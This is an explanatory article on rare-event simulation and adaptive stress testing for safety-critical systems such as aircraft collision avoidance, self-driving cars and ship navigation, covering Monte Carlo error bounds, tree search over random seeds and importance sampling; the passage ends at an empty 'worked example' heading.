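# Searching for likely failures and estimating rare ones: adaptive stress testing and rare-event simulation

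## Why rare failures defeat ordinary simulation

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to show up in ordinary simulation. Adaptive stress testing is a newer technique that searches a simulation for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Safety engineers apply both to systems that rarely fail but can do great harm when they do, such as aircraft collision avoidance software and self-driving cars. Researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to language models.

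Mid-air collisions show how rare such failures can be. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of roughly one per 650 million flight hours. Jet transports now fly more than 75 million hours a year worldwide, so at that rate they average more than eight years between collisions. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which regulators require on large aircraft, probably helps keep the rate low by telling pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. TCAS follows hand-written rules, while its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), derives its advice from a probabilistic model of encounters. Accidents are too rare to show in a reasonable time whether ACAS X is safer, so the two systems have to be compared in simulation, where failures are also rare.

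### The simulator and the three tasks

A simulator for safety testing runs a *system under test*, such as a collision avoidance program or a driving controller, in a simulated environment. At each time step, the system receives observations and chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state. *Disturbances*, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors, or another driver's lane change, also affect the environment. The *nominal distribution* is the probability model of these disturbances in real use. Engineers base it on expert knowledge or fit it to recorded data. The tester marks certain states as failures, and a run fails if it enters one of them. The sequence of disturbances that led there is a *failure path*.

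Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, built such a simulator for a prototype of ACAS X. In its simplest version, two aircraft approach each other, each carrying a copy of the program, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had supplied in compiled form with its internal state hidden. The starting positions and speeds come from a statistical model of US air traffic learned from radar data. The disturbances are the pilots' commands for speed, climb and turn, which the same model generates during the encounter. When the program issues its first advisory, the simulated pilot waits five seconds and then follows it exactly. A run fails if the aircraft are simultaneously within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the usual definition of a near mid-air collision. Nothing else in the simulator is random, so the starting state and the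 sequence of pilot commands determine the outcome.

Failure in this set-up depends on how the software and the aircraft behave together. Even when the software gives reasonable advice, the aircraft can come too close if one of them turns sharply at the wrong moment. The number of possible runs also grows exponentially with the number of time steps, so checking them all in a realistic simulator is infeasible. The remaining option is to treat the simulator as a black box and use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

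Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks a tester may set. Let x be the sequence of disturbances in a run and p(x) its probability, or probability density, under the nominal distribution.

- **Falsification:** find any x that ends in failure.
- **Most likely failure analysis:** among all x that end in failure, find the one with the greatest p(x).
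- **Failure probability estimation:** compute the total probability of all x that end in failure.

Falsification alone is often too easy to be informative. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test vehicle's lane at the last moment. No controller could avoid that collision, and a search that ignores probability will keep finding similar cases. Taking the nominal distribution into account separates the failures designers should worry about from those that would require extremely bad luck. Regulators deciding whether to accept a system also need an estimate of its failure probability to compare with a threshold, which a single example of failure does not provide.

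The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026) reflects how the field now divides this work. According to Penguin Random House's description, it starts with formulating validation problems, then moves on to sampling-based failure analysis, including falsification and failure probability estimation. It then covers formal methods for reachability analysis (working out which states a system can reach), as well as explainability and runtime monitoring. Stanford's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* also puts sampling before formal methods. Neither outline has a separate heading for most likely failure analysis, which Corso and colleagues treat as closely related to falsification because both produce a concrete failing run.

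### The cost of crude Monte Carlo

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is *crude Monte Carlo*, which draws n independent runs from the nominal distribution and reports the share that fail. From here on, p alone means the failure probability, while p(x) still means the nominal distribution.

Each run scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the score has mean p, the probability of failure. Squaring a 1 or a 0 leaves it unchanged, so the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so the estimate of p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n).

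This standard deviation gets smaller as p gets smaller, which is less comforting than it looks. An error of one in ten thousand hardly matters for an event with probability one half, but it swamps an event with probability one in a million. The useful measure is the *relative error*, the standard deviation divided by the true value:

relative error = √(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ p = √((1 − p)/(np))

For small p, the factor 1 − p is close to 1, so the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures occur, not on the total number of runs. A relative error of 10% requires np = 100, or n = 100/p runs. Even then, a 95% confidence interval extends about 20% to either side of the estimate, and halving the error takes four times as many runs.

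Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues state in *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999) that, for a fixed relative error, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/p as the event's probability p falls. If a simulation takes one second, estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about three years of computing. For one in a billion, it takes more than three thousand years.

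Lee and colleagues had this problem with their aircraft simulator. They compared crude Monte Carlo with a guided search for likely failure paths on 100 pairwise encounters, giving both methods equal computing time on a laptop. The guided search found more near-collisions as the time limit increased, while crude Monte Carlo found none at any limit they tried.

### When no run fails

When a tester sees no failures, the estimate of the failure probability p is zero, and the standard deviation formula then gives an error of zero too. Neither figure is very informative, so it is more useful to calculate the largest p at which seeing no failures would still be plausible.

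If each run fails with probability p, all n independent runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If p were higher than this, the tester would have seen at least one failure with more than 95% probability. After n runs without a failure, 3/n is therefore a 95% upper bound on p, a result called the rule of three.

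| Failure probability p | Runs to measure p with 10% relative error | Failure-free runs to put p below this value (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Showing that a small probability is below some bound therefore takes about a thirtieth as much data as measuring it, but that is still a lot. Based on Katz and colleagues' figures, it would take almost two billion flight hours without a collision, or 26 years of the world's present jet traffic, to show from flight experience alone that the collision rate is below one per 650 million hours.

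When no failures are observed, the bound on the failure probability depends heavily on the formula. Corso and colleagues illustrate this case with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of any bounded quantity. After n runs, the probability that the estimated failure rate is off by at least p₀ is at most 2exp(−2np₀²). Setting that to 5% gives p₀ ≈ 1.36/√n. After a million runs without a failure, the Hoeffding bound is about 1.4 in a thousand, whereas the rule of three gives 3 in a million, roughly 450 times tighter. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it ignores how little the pass/fail score varies when failures are rare.

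The 95% describes how often the procedure would give a valid bound over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular system's p is below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires a prior belief about p, which Corso and colleagues suggest expressing as a Beta distribution and updating after each run. If the prior treats all values of p as equally likely, the 95% upper bound after n runs without a failure is again almost exactly 3/n. A more optimistic prior gives a smaller upper bound, but that bound is only as well justified as the prior.

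All of this assumes independent runs from the nominal distribution. If a search steers towards failure and finds none, the 3/n bound does not apply, because the runs were not sampled that way. How sure one can be of safety after such a search is an open question, according to the Stanford AI Lab's overview of these methods.

### The scale of collision avoidance testing

The record of TCAS and ACAS X shows what crude counting can do when testers have large resources and a well-chosen starting point. Lee and colleagues reproduce these near-collision rates from FAA material, for TCAS version 7.1 and a version of ACAS Xa, the variant of ACAS X meant to replace it:

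| Encounter set | Encounters | TCAS, near-collisions per 10,000 | ACAS Xa, near-collisions per 10,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 17% |
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 20% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54% |

A rate of 4.361 in 10,000 over 75 million encounters corresponds to nearly 33,000 near-collisions. If the encounters were independent and equally weighted, the relative error would be about 0.6%. About 230,000 encounters would have been enough to measure the TCAS rate to within 10%, but comparing the two systems is harder because it requires measuring a small difference between two small rates. With separate samples, about 1.3 million encounters per system would make that difference three times the standard deviation of its estimate. Simulating the same encounters with both systems can reduce that number, because much of the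 random variation then cancels.

The rates for the same version of TCAS differ by a factor of almost 190 between the LLCEM and SA01 sets. A failure probability depends on the nominal distribution as well as the system, so quoting it without the distribution is close to meaningless.

These rates are also per encounter, and an encounter is already an unusual stretch of flight. The safety set in EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), for example, contains only encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and each simulated trajectory begins about a minute before the closest approach. This selection let the study's simulations represent about thirty billion flight hours, or four hundred years of the world's present jet traffic. The frequency of such encounters has to be estimated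 separately, here with models built on more than 12 million hours of European radar data. Even with this selection, some of EUROCONTROL's comparisons fell short of their 95% confidence target because resources were limited.

Other large test sets cannot be used to estimate probabilities. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) analysed about 8.4 million TCAS encounters whose designers had timed the aircraft's manoeuvres to produce worst cases. The set is useful for finding the limits of the system's performance, but the share of encounters that end badly is not an estimate of risk, because the designers did not draw the encounters from a model of real traffic.

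### From radiation shields to safety testing

Physicists met the same difficulty in the 1940s, when they wanted to calculate how much radiation passes through a thick shield. The shield stops nearly every simulated particle, just as a good controller survives nearly every simulated run. Kahn (1948), in *Particle histories for plane slabs*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, looked for a compromise between many easily calculated particle histories and fewer, more complicated ones. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds importance sampling, which draws from an altered distribution and corrects each draw with a weight, in papers by Herman Kahn and Gerald Goertzel dated a week apart in June 1949. Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting, which copies particles as they enter more important regions, in 1951. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, listed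 both techniques among general ways to make such calculations more efficient. By the 1990s, engineers in telecommunications and computing needed such methods to verify tiny probabilities of buffer overflow and system failure, as Glasserman and colleagues describe. Researchers testing vehicles and aircraft systems took up importance sampling and the related cross-entropy method in the 2010s. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these methods improve on crude Monte Carlo, but object that they don't use the problem's sequential structure, in which a failure builds up over many time steps and a search can learn from each of them.

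## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure path

Because a failure unfolds as a sequence of steps, a search can return to a promising point in an earlier run and try something different from there, instead of starting afresh each time. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced adaptive stress testing based on this idea in 2015, and Lee and colleagues developed it further in their 2018 article.

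### The problem as a series of decisions

Let sₜ be the state of the simulator at time step t, and xₜ the disturbance at that step. The nominal distribution gives this disturbance a probability p(xₜ | sₜ), or a probability density if disturbances vary continuously. The probability can depend on the state, since a pilot who is already turning is more likely to keep turning. For a run that ends at step T, the task is to choose the disturbances so as to

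maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being a failure state.

The solution is the most likely failure path from the fixed starting state s₀. The product does not include the probability of s₀.

Lee and colleagues treat this problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The process then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The aim is to maximize the total reward, or *return*, on average. *Reinforcement learning* algorithms learn to do this by trial and error. They need to run the process but don't need its equations, so they suit a black-box simulator.

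In adaptive stress testing, the decision-maker is the search algorithm, and its actions are the disturbances. The system under test also makes decisions, but the search treats it as part of the environment. Once the algorithm controls every disturbance, nothing random remains, so the same actions always produce the same run.

### The reward

Reinforcement learning adds rewards together, whereas the original problem multiplies probabilities. Logarithms bridge the gap, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. The reward has three parts:

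- at each step before the end, the log-likelihood log p(xₜ | sₜ);
- if the run ends in failure, a constant bonus B, which is zero or more;
- if the run ends safely, −d, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure chosen by the tester of how close the run came to failure.

A disturbance with probability one in ten lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3, and one with probability one in a thousand lowers it by 6.9, so the algorithm is penalized for every unlikely disturbance it uses. In the aircraft simulator, d is the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point.

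The 2015 paper began with a simpler reward of zero for a failure and minus infinity for a safe ending. This matches the original problem exactly, because a failing path scores its own log-likelihood and every safe path is ruled out. But every run scores the same until the first failure is found, so the reward is nearly useless for guiding the search, and the algorithm is, in Lee and colleagues' words, "largely just using Monte Carlo". They therefore replaced minus infinity with a large penalty that shrinks as the aircraft come closer together.

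### When the highest return is the most likely failure

A finite penalty weakens the link to the original problem. Write L for the sum of the log-likelihoods along a path. A failing path scores L + B and a safe one scores L − d. The most likely failure path has the highest return only if, for every safe path,

B + d > L(safe path) − L(most likely failure path).

Suppose the most likely failure path has L = −60, while an uneventful run has L = −20 and a miss distance of 5. Without a bonus, the failure scores −60 and the safe run scores −25. Even a perfect optimiser would return the safe run, and the tester might conclude that the system cannot fail from that starting state. Any bonus above 35 ranks the failure above this safe run. Once the bonus is large enough to rank the failure above every safe path, increasing it further doesn't change the answer, because all failing paths receive the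 same bonus and differ only in likelihood.

Lee and colleagues say that the difference between bonus and penalty has to be "sufficiently large", but their derivation makes it hard to see how large. Its last line invalidly replaces the sum of logarithms with the product of probabilities while leaving B and d unchanged. A product of probabilities lies between 0 and 1, so a bonus of 1 would always be enough in the altered formula, but with the sum of logarithms the required difference can be in the tens or hundreds.

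In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) add a fixed penalty for every safe ending and say that even a very unlikely failure will then clearly outscore any safe run. That also depends on the size of the penalty. Their examples use 10,000 for a controller that balances a pole on a cart and 100,000 for a car at a crosswalk, which is probably ample. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) note that testers generally set the bonus B to zero, so the miss distance alone has to ensure that failures outscore safe runs.

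For aircraft, measuring the miss distance d in feet may be enough to keep safe paths from outscoring the most likely failure. Two aircraft that avoid a near mid-air collision always stay more than 100 feet apart vertically or 500 feet apart horizontally, so d is at least 100. A safe path could then outscore the most likely failure only if its density were more than e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times greater. The near-collisions that Lee and colleagues describe have densities between about 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻⁴, so a gap that large seems unlikely, though it is possible because densities can exceed one. In nautical miles, 100 feet is only about 0.016, so a safe path could outscore the most likely failure with a density less than 2% greater.

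Miss distance is also an imperfect guide to failure. An aircraft that passes 150 feet directly above another is safe by the official definition, but two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically are in a near-collision. Miss distance can therefore steer the search towards a close vertical pass when a failure lies in another direction.

### Controlling a simulator through its random seeds

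Lee and colleagues used tree search, which has to return to earlier states repeatedly. They could not save or restore the internal state of ACAS X because it was hidden, so they controlled the simulator's random numbers instead. These come from a *pseudorandom number generator*, which always gives the same sequence when it starts from the same number, or *seed*. Setting the seed before each time step therefore fixes the disturbance the simulator will draw.

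The search therefore chooses seeds instead of disturbances. The simulator must be able to reset to the starting state, advance one step using a given seed, and report whether the run has ended. At each step it also returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance. The algorithm cannot see the simulator's state, so it identifies each state by the list of seeds that led there, and it returns to a state by resetting the simulator and replaying those seeds. The final output is also a list of seeds, so engineers can replay the failure exactly.

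Adaptive stress testing can treat the system under test as a black box, but it needs more access to the simulator around it. Moss and colleagues point out that the environment may need to be fully accessible, because the method requires the probability of each disturbance.

The drawback of seeds is that similar seeds don't produce similar disturbances. Seeds 41 and 42 may give a calm wind and a gale, so the algorithm cannot make a gust slightly stronger to see whether that brings the system closer to failure. A randomly chosen seed also produces an ordinary draw from the nominal distribution, so extreme disturbances are as rare as in crude Monte Carlo. The search improves on crude Monte Carlo by keeping the useful draws and building on them.

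### The tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search*, best known for its success in computer Go, builds a tree of the choices it has explored and chooses at random beyond the tree's edge. Here the root is the starting state, each branch is a seed, and each node is the state that a sequence of seeds leads to. For every branch, the algorithm records how often it has tried the seed and the average return that followed. One iteration goes as follows.

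1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm picks the seed with the greatest value of Q + c√(ln N / n). Q is the seed's average return so far, N is the number of visits to the node, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this seed there, and c sets how much to explore.
2. **Progressive widening.** Before choosing among existing seeds, the algorithm checks how many the node has. If there are fewer than kN^α, it draws a new seed at random and tries that one.
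3. **Expansion and rollout.** When it reaches a state outside the tree, the algorithm adds a node there and finishes the run with random seeds.
4. **Update.** It adds up the rewards and adjusts the averages along the path. If the return is the highest so far, it stores the whole list of seeds.

The second term in the selection formula keeps the algorithm from settling on one seed too early. In the aircraft experiments, c was 100. At a node with 100 visits, the term adds about 215 to the score of a seed tried once and about 48 to the score of a seed tried 20 times. Of these two, the algorithm therefore picks the seed tried once unless its average return is more than 167 lower.

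Progressive widening is necessary because there are far more seeds than the algorithm could try. Without a limit, it would draw a new one at every visit and never learn much about any of them. With Lee and colleagues' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has 4 seeds after 10 visits, about 25 after 100 and about 320 after 2,000. A disturbance with a one-in-ten-thousand probability at the first step is therefore unlikely to be tried, even if it leads straight to failure.

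In a game, tree search picks the next move and uses random rollouts only to evaluate moves. In stress testing, a rollout that ends in failure is already a complete answer, because anyone can replay it. The 2015 algorithm fixed one seed at a time and then searched again from the next state. The later version keeps the best run found anywhere in the search.

The averages that guide the search don't quite suit a tester who wants the single best path. A branch with one likely failure among a hundred safe runs has a mediocre average, so the algorithm may neglect it. Tree search with progressive widening converges on the best solution as the number of iterations grows without limit, but after a few thousand iterations it returns the best path found so far, and a more likely failure may well exist.

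### Near-collisions in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting states from the US traffic model, ran 2,000 iterations on each with up to 50 one-second time steps, and found near-collisions in 18. Crude Monte Carlo found none in the two-aircraft comparison noted earlier, with equal computing time. For three aircraft, they spaced the planes evenly around a circle, all heading for the centre and due to reach it after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. They found near-collisions in 25 of 100 such encounters, using 1,000 iterations on each.

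The algorithm chose the pilots' commands to cause near-collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. In the other 82 encounters, the search may have missed a near-collision, or none may have been reachable from the starting state.

Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told the first aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The first aircraft therefore began its climb from below the other. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay left too little time, and the near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. The path's probability density was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is useful for ranking paths but is not the probability of a collision.

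Other failures involved an aircraft turning at about one and a half times the standard rate, or a pilot manoeuvring hard against the advice before starting to follow it. In some, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes until one suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues think this last kind is even rarer in practice than their model implies, because the simulator left out the warnings about nearby traffic that real collision avoidance systems give pilots well before telling them to climb or descend. How realistic the "most likely" failure is depends on how realistic the nominal distribution is.

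The three-aircraft search found a failure more specific to the design of ACAS X. When the system advises a pilot, it also sends a message to other aircraft so that two of them do not both climb or both descend. Each message coordinates only two aircraft, so when there are three, one can receive conflicting messages from the other two. It then normally stays level while they climb or descend around it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. They all got the same instruction on vertical speed and closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

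The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it. The search had therefore found a real design problem without any information about the program's internals, which is better evidence of its usefulness than the number of near-collisions. The researchers judged most of its other findings to be very rare in operation, and fixing those has drawbacks. For example, if ACAS X intervened earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, it would also issue more unnecessary alerts.

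### Comparing two systems

A regulator deciding whether to replace TCAS wants to know whether the new system fails in situations the old one would have handled. In *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues search for such cases by running two simulators side by side. One contains the system under test, the other contains a baseline system, and both receive the same seeds. The pilots behave identically until the systems give different advice, after which each simulation draws disturbances according to its own state.

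The reward for the system under test is the same as before, with a bonus for failure and −d₁ for a safe ending. The signs are reversed for the baseline, so a failure subtracts B and a safe ending adds d₂. The algorithm also adds the log-likelihoods from both simulators. The tree search needs no changes because the two simulators together behave like one simulator that takes seeds as input.

The size of the bonus matters more here than in the single-system search. Ignoring likelihood, a path on which only the system under test fails scores B + d₂. A path on which neither system fails scores d₂ − d₁, which can be large just because the baseline kept the aircraft thousands of feet apart. If the bonus is small, the algorithm may score higher by widening the baseline's safety margin than by making the system under test fail.

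The search covered 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and used about three hours of processor time for each, or 8,100 hours in all. It returned the ten highest-scoring paths per encounter, for a total of 27,000. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for pilots who accelerate heavily against an advisory, to avoid finding more examples of a weakness the developers already knew about. They then checked which paths contained a near-collision, and later repeated the search with the two systems' roles swapped.

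| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near-collision, of 27,000 | Starting encounters they came from, of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS had 39% more failures, in line with earlier Monte Carlo studies that favoured ACAS X. The 39% figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because paths from the same starting encounter tend to resemble each other, so encounters are a better count than paths. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, a split as uneven as 10 to 22 encounters would still occur about one time in twenty. How easily a search can defeat a system is also different from how often the system fails in real traffic.

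The individual cases are more useful than the totals. In one, both aircraft were moving vertically towards each other at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X issued advisories to level off, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before they could do so. It then issued stronger advisories in the original direction, which now brought them back together. In the same encounter, TCAS issued no advisories and the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert late, which reduces unnecessary alerts but is a disadvantage in encounters with high vertical speeds.

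TCAS failed in a different way when two aircraft approached almost head-on at the same altitude. It issued advice just as they were crossing, and following that advice brought them closer together. It then reversed the advice, but by the time each pilot responded, the aircraft had crossed again. They crossed three times before the near-collision. ACAS X issued its advice slightly earlier and did not reverse it.

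The failure with the highest reported density, 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, involved an aircraft turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second, yet Lee and colleagues call this maneuver operationally very rare. In another failure, they could not say how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions. The search does not count the probability of the starting state, so it can rate a path as likely even though few flights would begin that way.

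### Neural networks in place of the tree

A tree search starts from scratch for every encounter, and seeds prevent it from making small adjustments. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) replaced the tree with a neural network. The network takes the relative positions and speeds of a car and nearby pedestrians, and outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the next disturbance is drawn. Training makes disturbances that led to high returns more likely.

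The test case was a car approaching a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians. The disturbances were the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrians. Both the tree search and the network found collisions in all three scenarios, but the network's collisions had better returns (−62 against −131, −1.7 against −38, and −52 against −161). Part of the difference came from sensor noise, which the tree search could not reduce to exactly zero at every step, so many tiny errors added up.

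Koren and colleagues say that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search. Their results support this for the two harder scenarios, but in the easiest one the figure was about 43%. They calculated these percentages after multiplying the tree search's average step count by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. In the easiest scenario, a single tree search found its first collision after about 18,500 steps, while the network took 800,000 to converge.

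Their reward also replaces the log-likelihood with a term based on the *Mahalanobis distance* M, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its expected value, taking several variables into account. For a normal distribution, a disturbance lowers the log-likelihood by M²/2 but lowers the reward by log(1 + M). One disturbance of four standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by 8, while four disturbances of one standard deviation each lower it by 2 in total, so the four small ones are far more likely. But the large one lowers the reward by 1.6 and the small ones lower it by 2.8, so the reward favors the large one. The search can therefore return a path that is not the most likely failure under its own nominal distribution.

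In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, for instance by turning into the car's path. Only the remaining collision revealed a fault in the controller, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, but that requires a formal definition of responsibility.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed two further limits. Their network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one step to the next, so it can work from its own past actions without access to the simulator's state. It also takes the starting conditions as an input, so one trained network covers a range of them. They divided five starting variables, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, into 32 regions.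 The new network found collisions in all 32, while tree search found them in 21 and the earlier type of network in 29.

That comparison favours the new network somewhat, because it could try many starting points in each region while the others had only the centre. From the same 32 centre points, it found 25 collisions, fewer than the earlier network but with better returns on average. The most likely collision it found did not start from any of the centre points, so a coarse grid would have missed it. (Koren and Kochenderfer used M itself as the cost of a disturbance, under which one disturbance of four standard deviations and four of one standard deviation would tie.)

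### When the probability model or miss distance is missing

Some simulations have no usable nominal distribution. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) tested a self-driving controller on a simulated three-lane highway, where the search chose actions for the eight nearest vehicles. Each vehicle could move one lane left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing, giving 390,625 combinations at each step. The drivers also react to each other, so assigning a realistic probability to each combination may be infeasible.

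Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label driving situations as dangerous or safe and trained a classifier on the answers. The classifier's score replaced the log-likelihood in the reward, and where the classifier was uncertain, the reward relied more on the distance to the car ahead. In one of two test set-ups, the median share of time steps that broke a published set of safe-driving rules was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that used distance alone. These failures contain more dangerous driving, but the reward does not favour likely ones, so the method is closer to falsification than to most likely failure analysis.

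When no miss distance is available, Lee and colleagues suggest using a large negative constant in its place. Safe runs then differ only in their likelihood, so until the tree search finds a failure, it favours the most ordinary disturbances, which are the least likely to cause one. It could even do worse than crude Monte Carlo.

Researchers have since tried solvers that depend less on such guidance. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them. *Go-Explore* keeps an archive of the varied states it has reached and explores from them, which can work without any measure of distance to failure. The *backward algorithm* starts with a known failure. It trains from a point near the end of that run, then from progressively earlier points, looking for a better route to the same outcome.

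### Flight management and ships

Moss and colleagues applied the tree search to part of a commercial flight management system still in development. This component predicts an aircraft's path from its flight plan. The disturbances were the positions of up to 12 waypoints and the wind at each. A run failed if the component's length for a turn differed too much from the length calculated from the turn's angle and radius. The component needs a complete flight plan, so the search built each plan one waypoint at a time and ran the component only at the end.

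Each method had 5,000 runs. The tree search produced 4,394 failures, the cross-entropy method 24, and crude Monte Carlo 5. Routes sampled from a real navigation database produced none. Many of the tree search's failures are nearly the same, because once it has found a failure it keeps returning to it in search of a more likely version. Many others came from two identical waypoints in a row. Crude Monte Carlo found its first failure by run 128, compared with run 61 for the tree search, so failures were not especially rare in this simulator. Only the tree search found the more interesting failures, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one, they were about 486 feet apart and the predicted turn ran roughly three nautical miles past its intended end.

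Moss and colleagues also wanted severe failures, so they changed the reward. A safe run scores log p − d, where p is here the likelihood of the whole path. A failing run scores 100 times that expression, with d negative for failures and more negative for worse ones. Multiplying by 100 raises the score only when the expression is positive. If a mild failure has log p = −200 and d = −50, it scores −15,000, while an equally likely safe run with d = 400 scores −600. The search can therefore pass over mild but likely failures, and its highest-scoring path balances severity against likelihood.

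For ships, the main obstacle is again hidden state. Shipbuilders often combine simulations of engines, steering and navigation from different suppliers, who do not disclose the internal workings. Sitorus and colleagues used a recurrent network to compensate for what the search cannot observe. The search uses the routes of other ships as disturbances to test a collision avoidance program on the ship in the middle.

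An earlier version of their method controlled one other ship and found near-collisions but no collisions. The new version controls several. Each ship receives a new waypoint only when it reaches the previous one, and every waypoint has to bring it closer to its destination. This prevents the constant, aggressive steering that made earlier ship tests unrealistic. The reward also discourages abrupt changes of course. The trained network worked across different traffic situations and could be adapted to another version of the collision avoidance program, so developers could test a new release without building a new search.

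## Importance sampling: drawing from an altered distribution and correcting for it

Like adaptive stress testing, importance sampling steers a simulation towards failure, but it also yields an estimate of the failure probability. It draws disturbances at random from an altered distribution whose probabilities the tester can calculate. If the altered distribution makes a run a hundred times more common than in real use, the tester counts it as a hundredth of a run. With this correction, the estimate is the same on average as one from the unaltered distribution.

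### The identity and the estimator

Let F(x) be 1 if the sequence of disturbances x ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability p is the sum of F(x)p(x) over all x, or an integral if disturbances vary continuously. Choose another distribution q(x), the *proposal*, and multiply and divide each term by it:

p = Σ F(x) p(x) = Σ F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x)

The last expression is the mean of F(x)p(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. The ratio w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the *importance weight*. To estimate p, the tester draws n sequences from q, simulates each one, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n:

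p̂ = (1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Crude Monte Carlo is the special case in which q is the nominal distribution and every weight is 1.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals p, as long as q(x) is positive for every failure path with positive p(x). *Monte Carlo Methods*, by Kroese and Rubinstein, states this condition. The proposal can be zero on safe paths because they add nothing to the sum. If it is zero on some failure paths, the estimate is too low on average by the total probability of those paths.

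That shortfall is sometimes trivial. Lam (2021), in *Variance Reduction and Rare-Event Simulation*, asks students whether a uniform distribution from −20 to 20 could be used to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10. Strictly speaking, it could not, because it never produces values above 20, but those values account for less than one part in 10⁶⁵ of the probability.

Importance sampling needs more control over the simulator than the seed-based tree search does. The tester must be able to draw disturbances from q and compute both p(x) and q(x) for each failing run.

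### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the failure distribution:

q*(x) = F(x) p(x) / p

Every draw from q* fails and has the weight p(x)/q*(x) = p, so a single run would give the exact failure probability, with zero variance.

However, the formula contains p, so computing the weight requires already knowing the answer. Sampling from q* is also hard. The obvious method, running crude Monte Carlo and keeping the failures, takes 1/p runs on average for each failure. But q* is still a useful target. Like q*, a good proposal makes failures common and raises the probability of all failure paths by about the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay about the same as in real use.

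Sometimes the tester can compute p(x) only up to an unknown constant. The usual remedy is to divide the sum of the weights of the failing draws by the sum of all the weights, so that the constant cancels. This *self-normalized* estimate requires q to be positive wherever p(x) is, including on safe runs. Even the best proposal leaves some variance, which *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) describes as a fundamental limit. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo: Importance sampling*, notes that for a rare event this best proposal puts half its draws on failures. Owen's variance formula implies that reaching a 10% relative error then takes about 400 draws, even with this proposal.

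### A worked example

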